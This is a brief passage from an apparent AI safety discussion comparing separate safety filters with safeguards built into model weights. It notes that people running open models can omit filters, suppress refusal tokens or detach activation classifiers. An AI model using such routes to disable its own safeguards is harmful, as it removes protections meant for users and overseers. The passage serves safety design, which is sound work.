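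A separate filter protects only the systems that run it. Xu and colleagues pointed out that anyone who downloads an openly released model can leave out its filter. This is a strong reason to build safety into the weights as well. Some built-in designs have the same weakness, since anyone who runs the model can suppress a refusal token or detach an activation classifier. Undoing baked-in replies or trained reasoning, however, takes further training or a successful attack.
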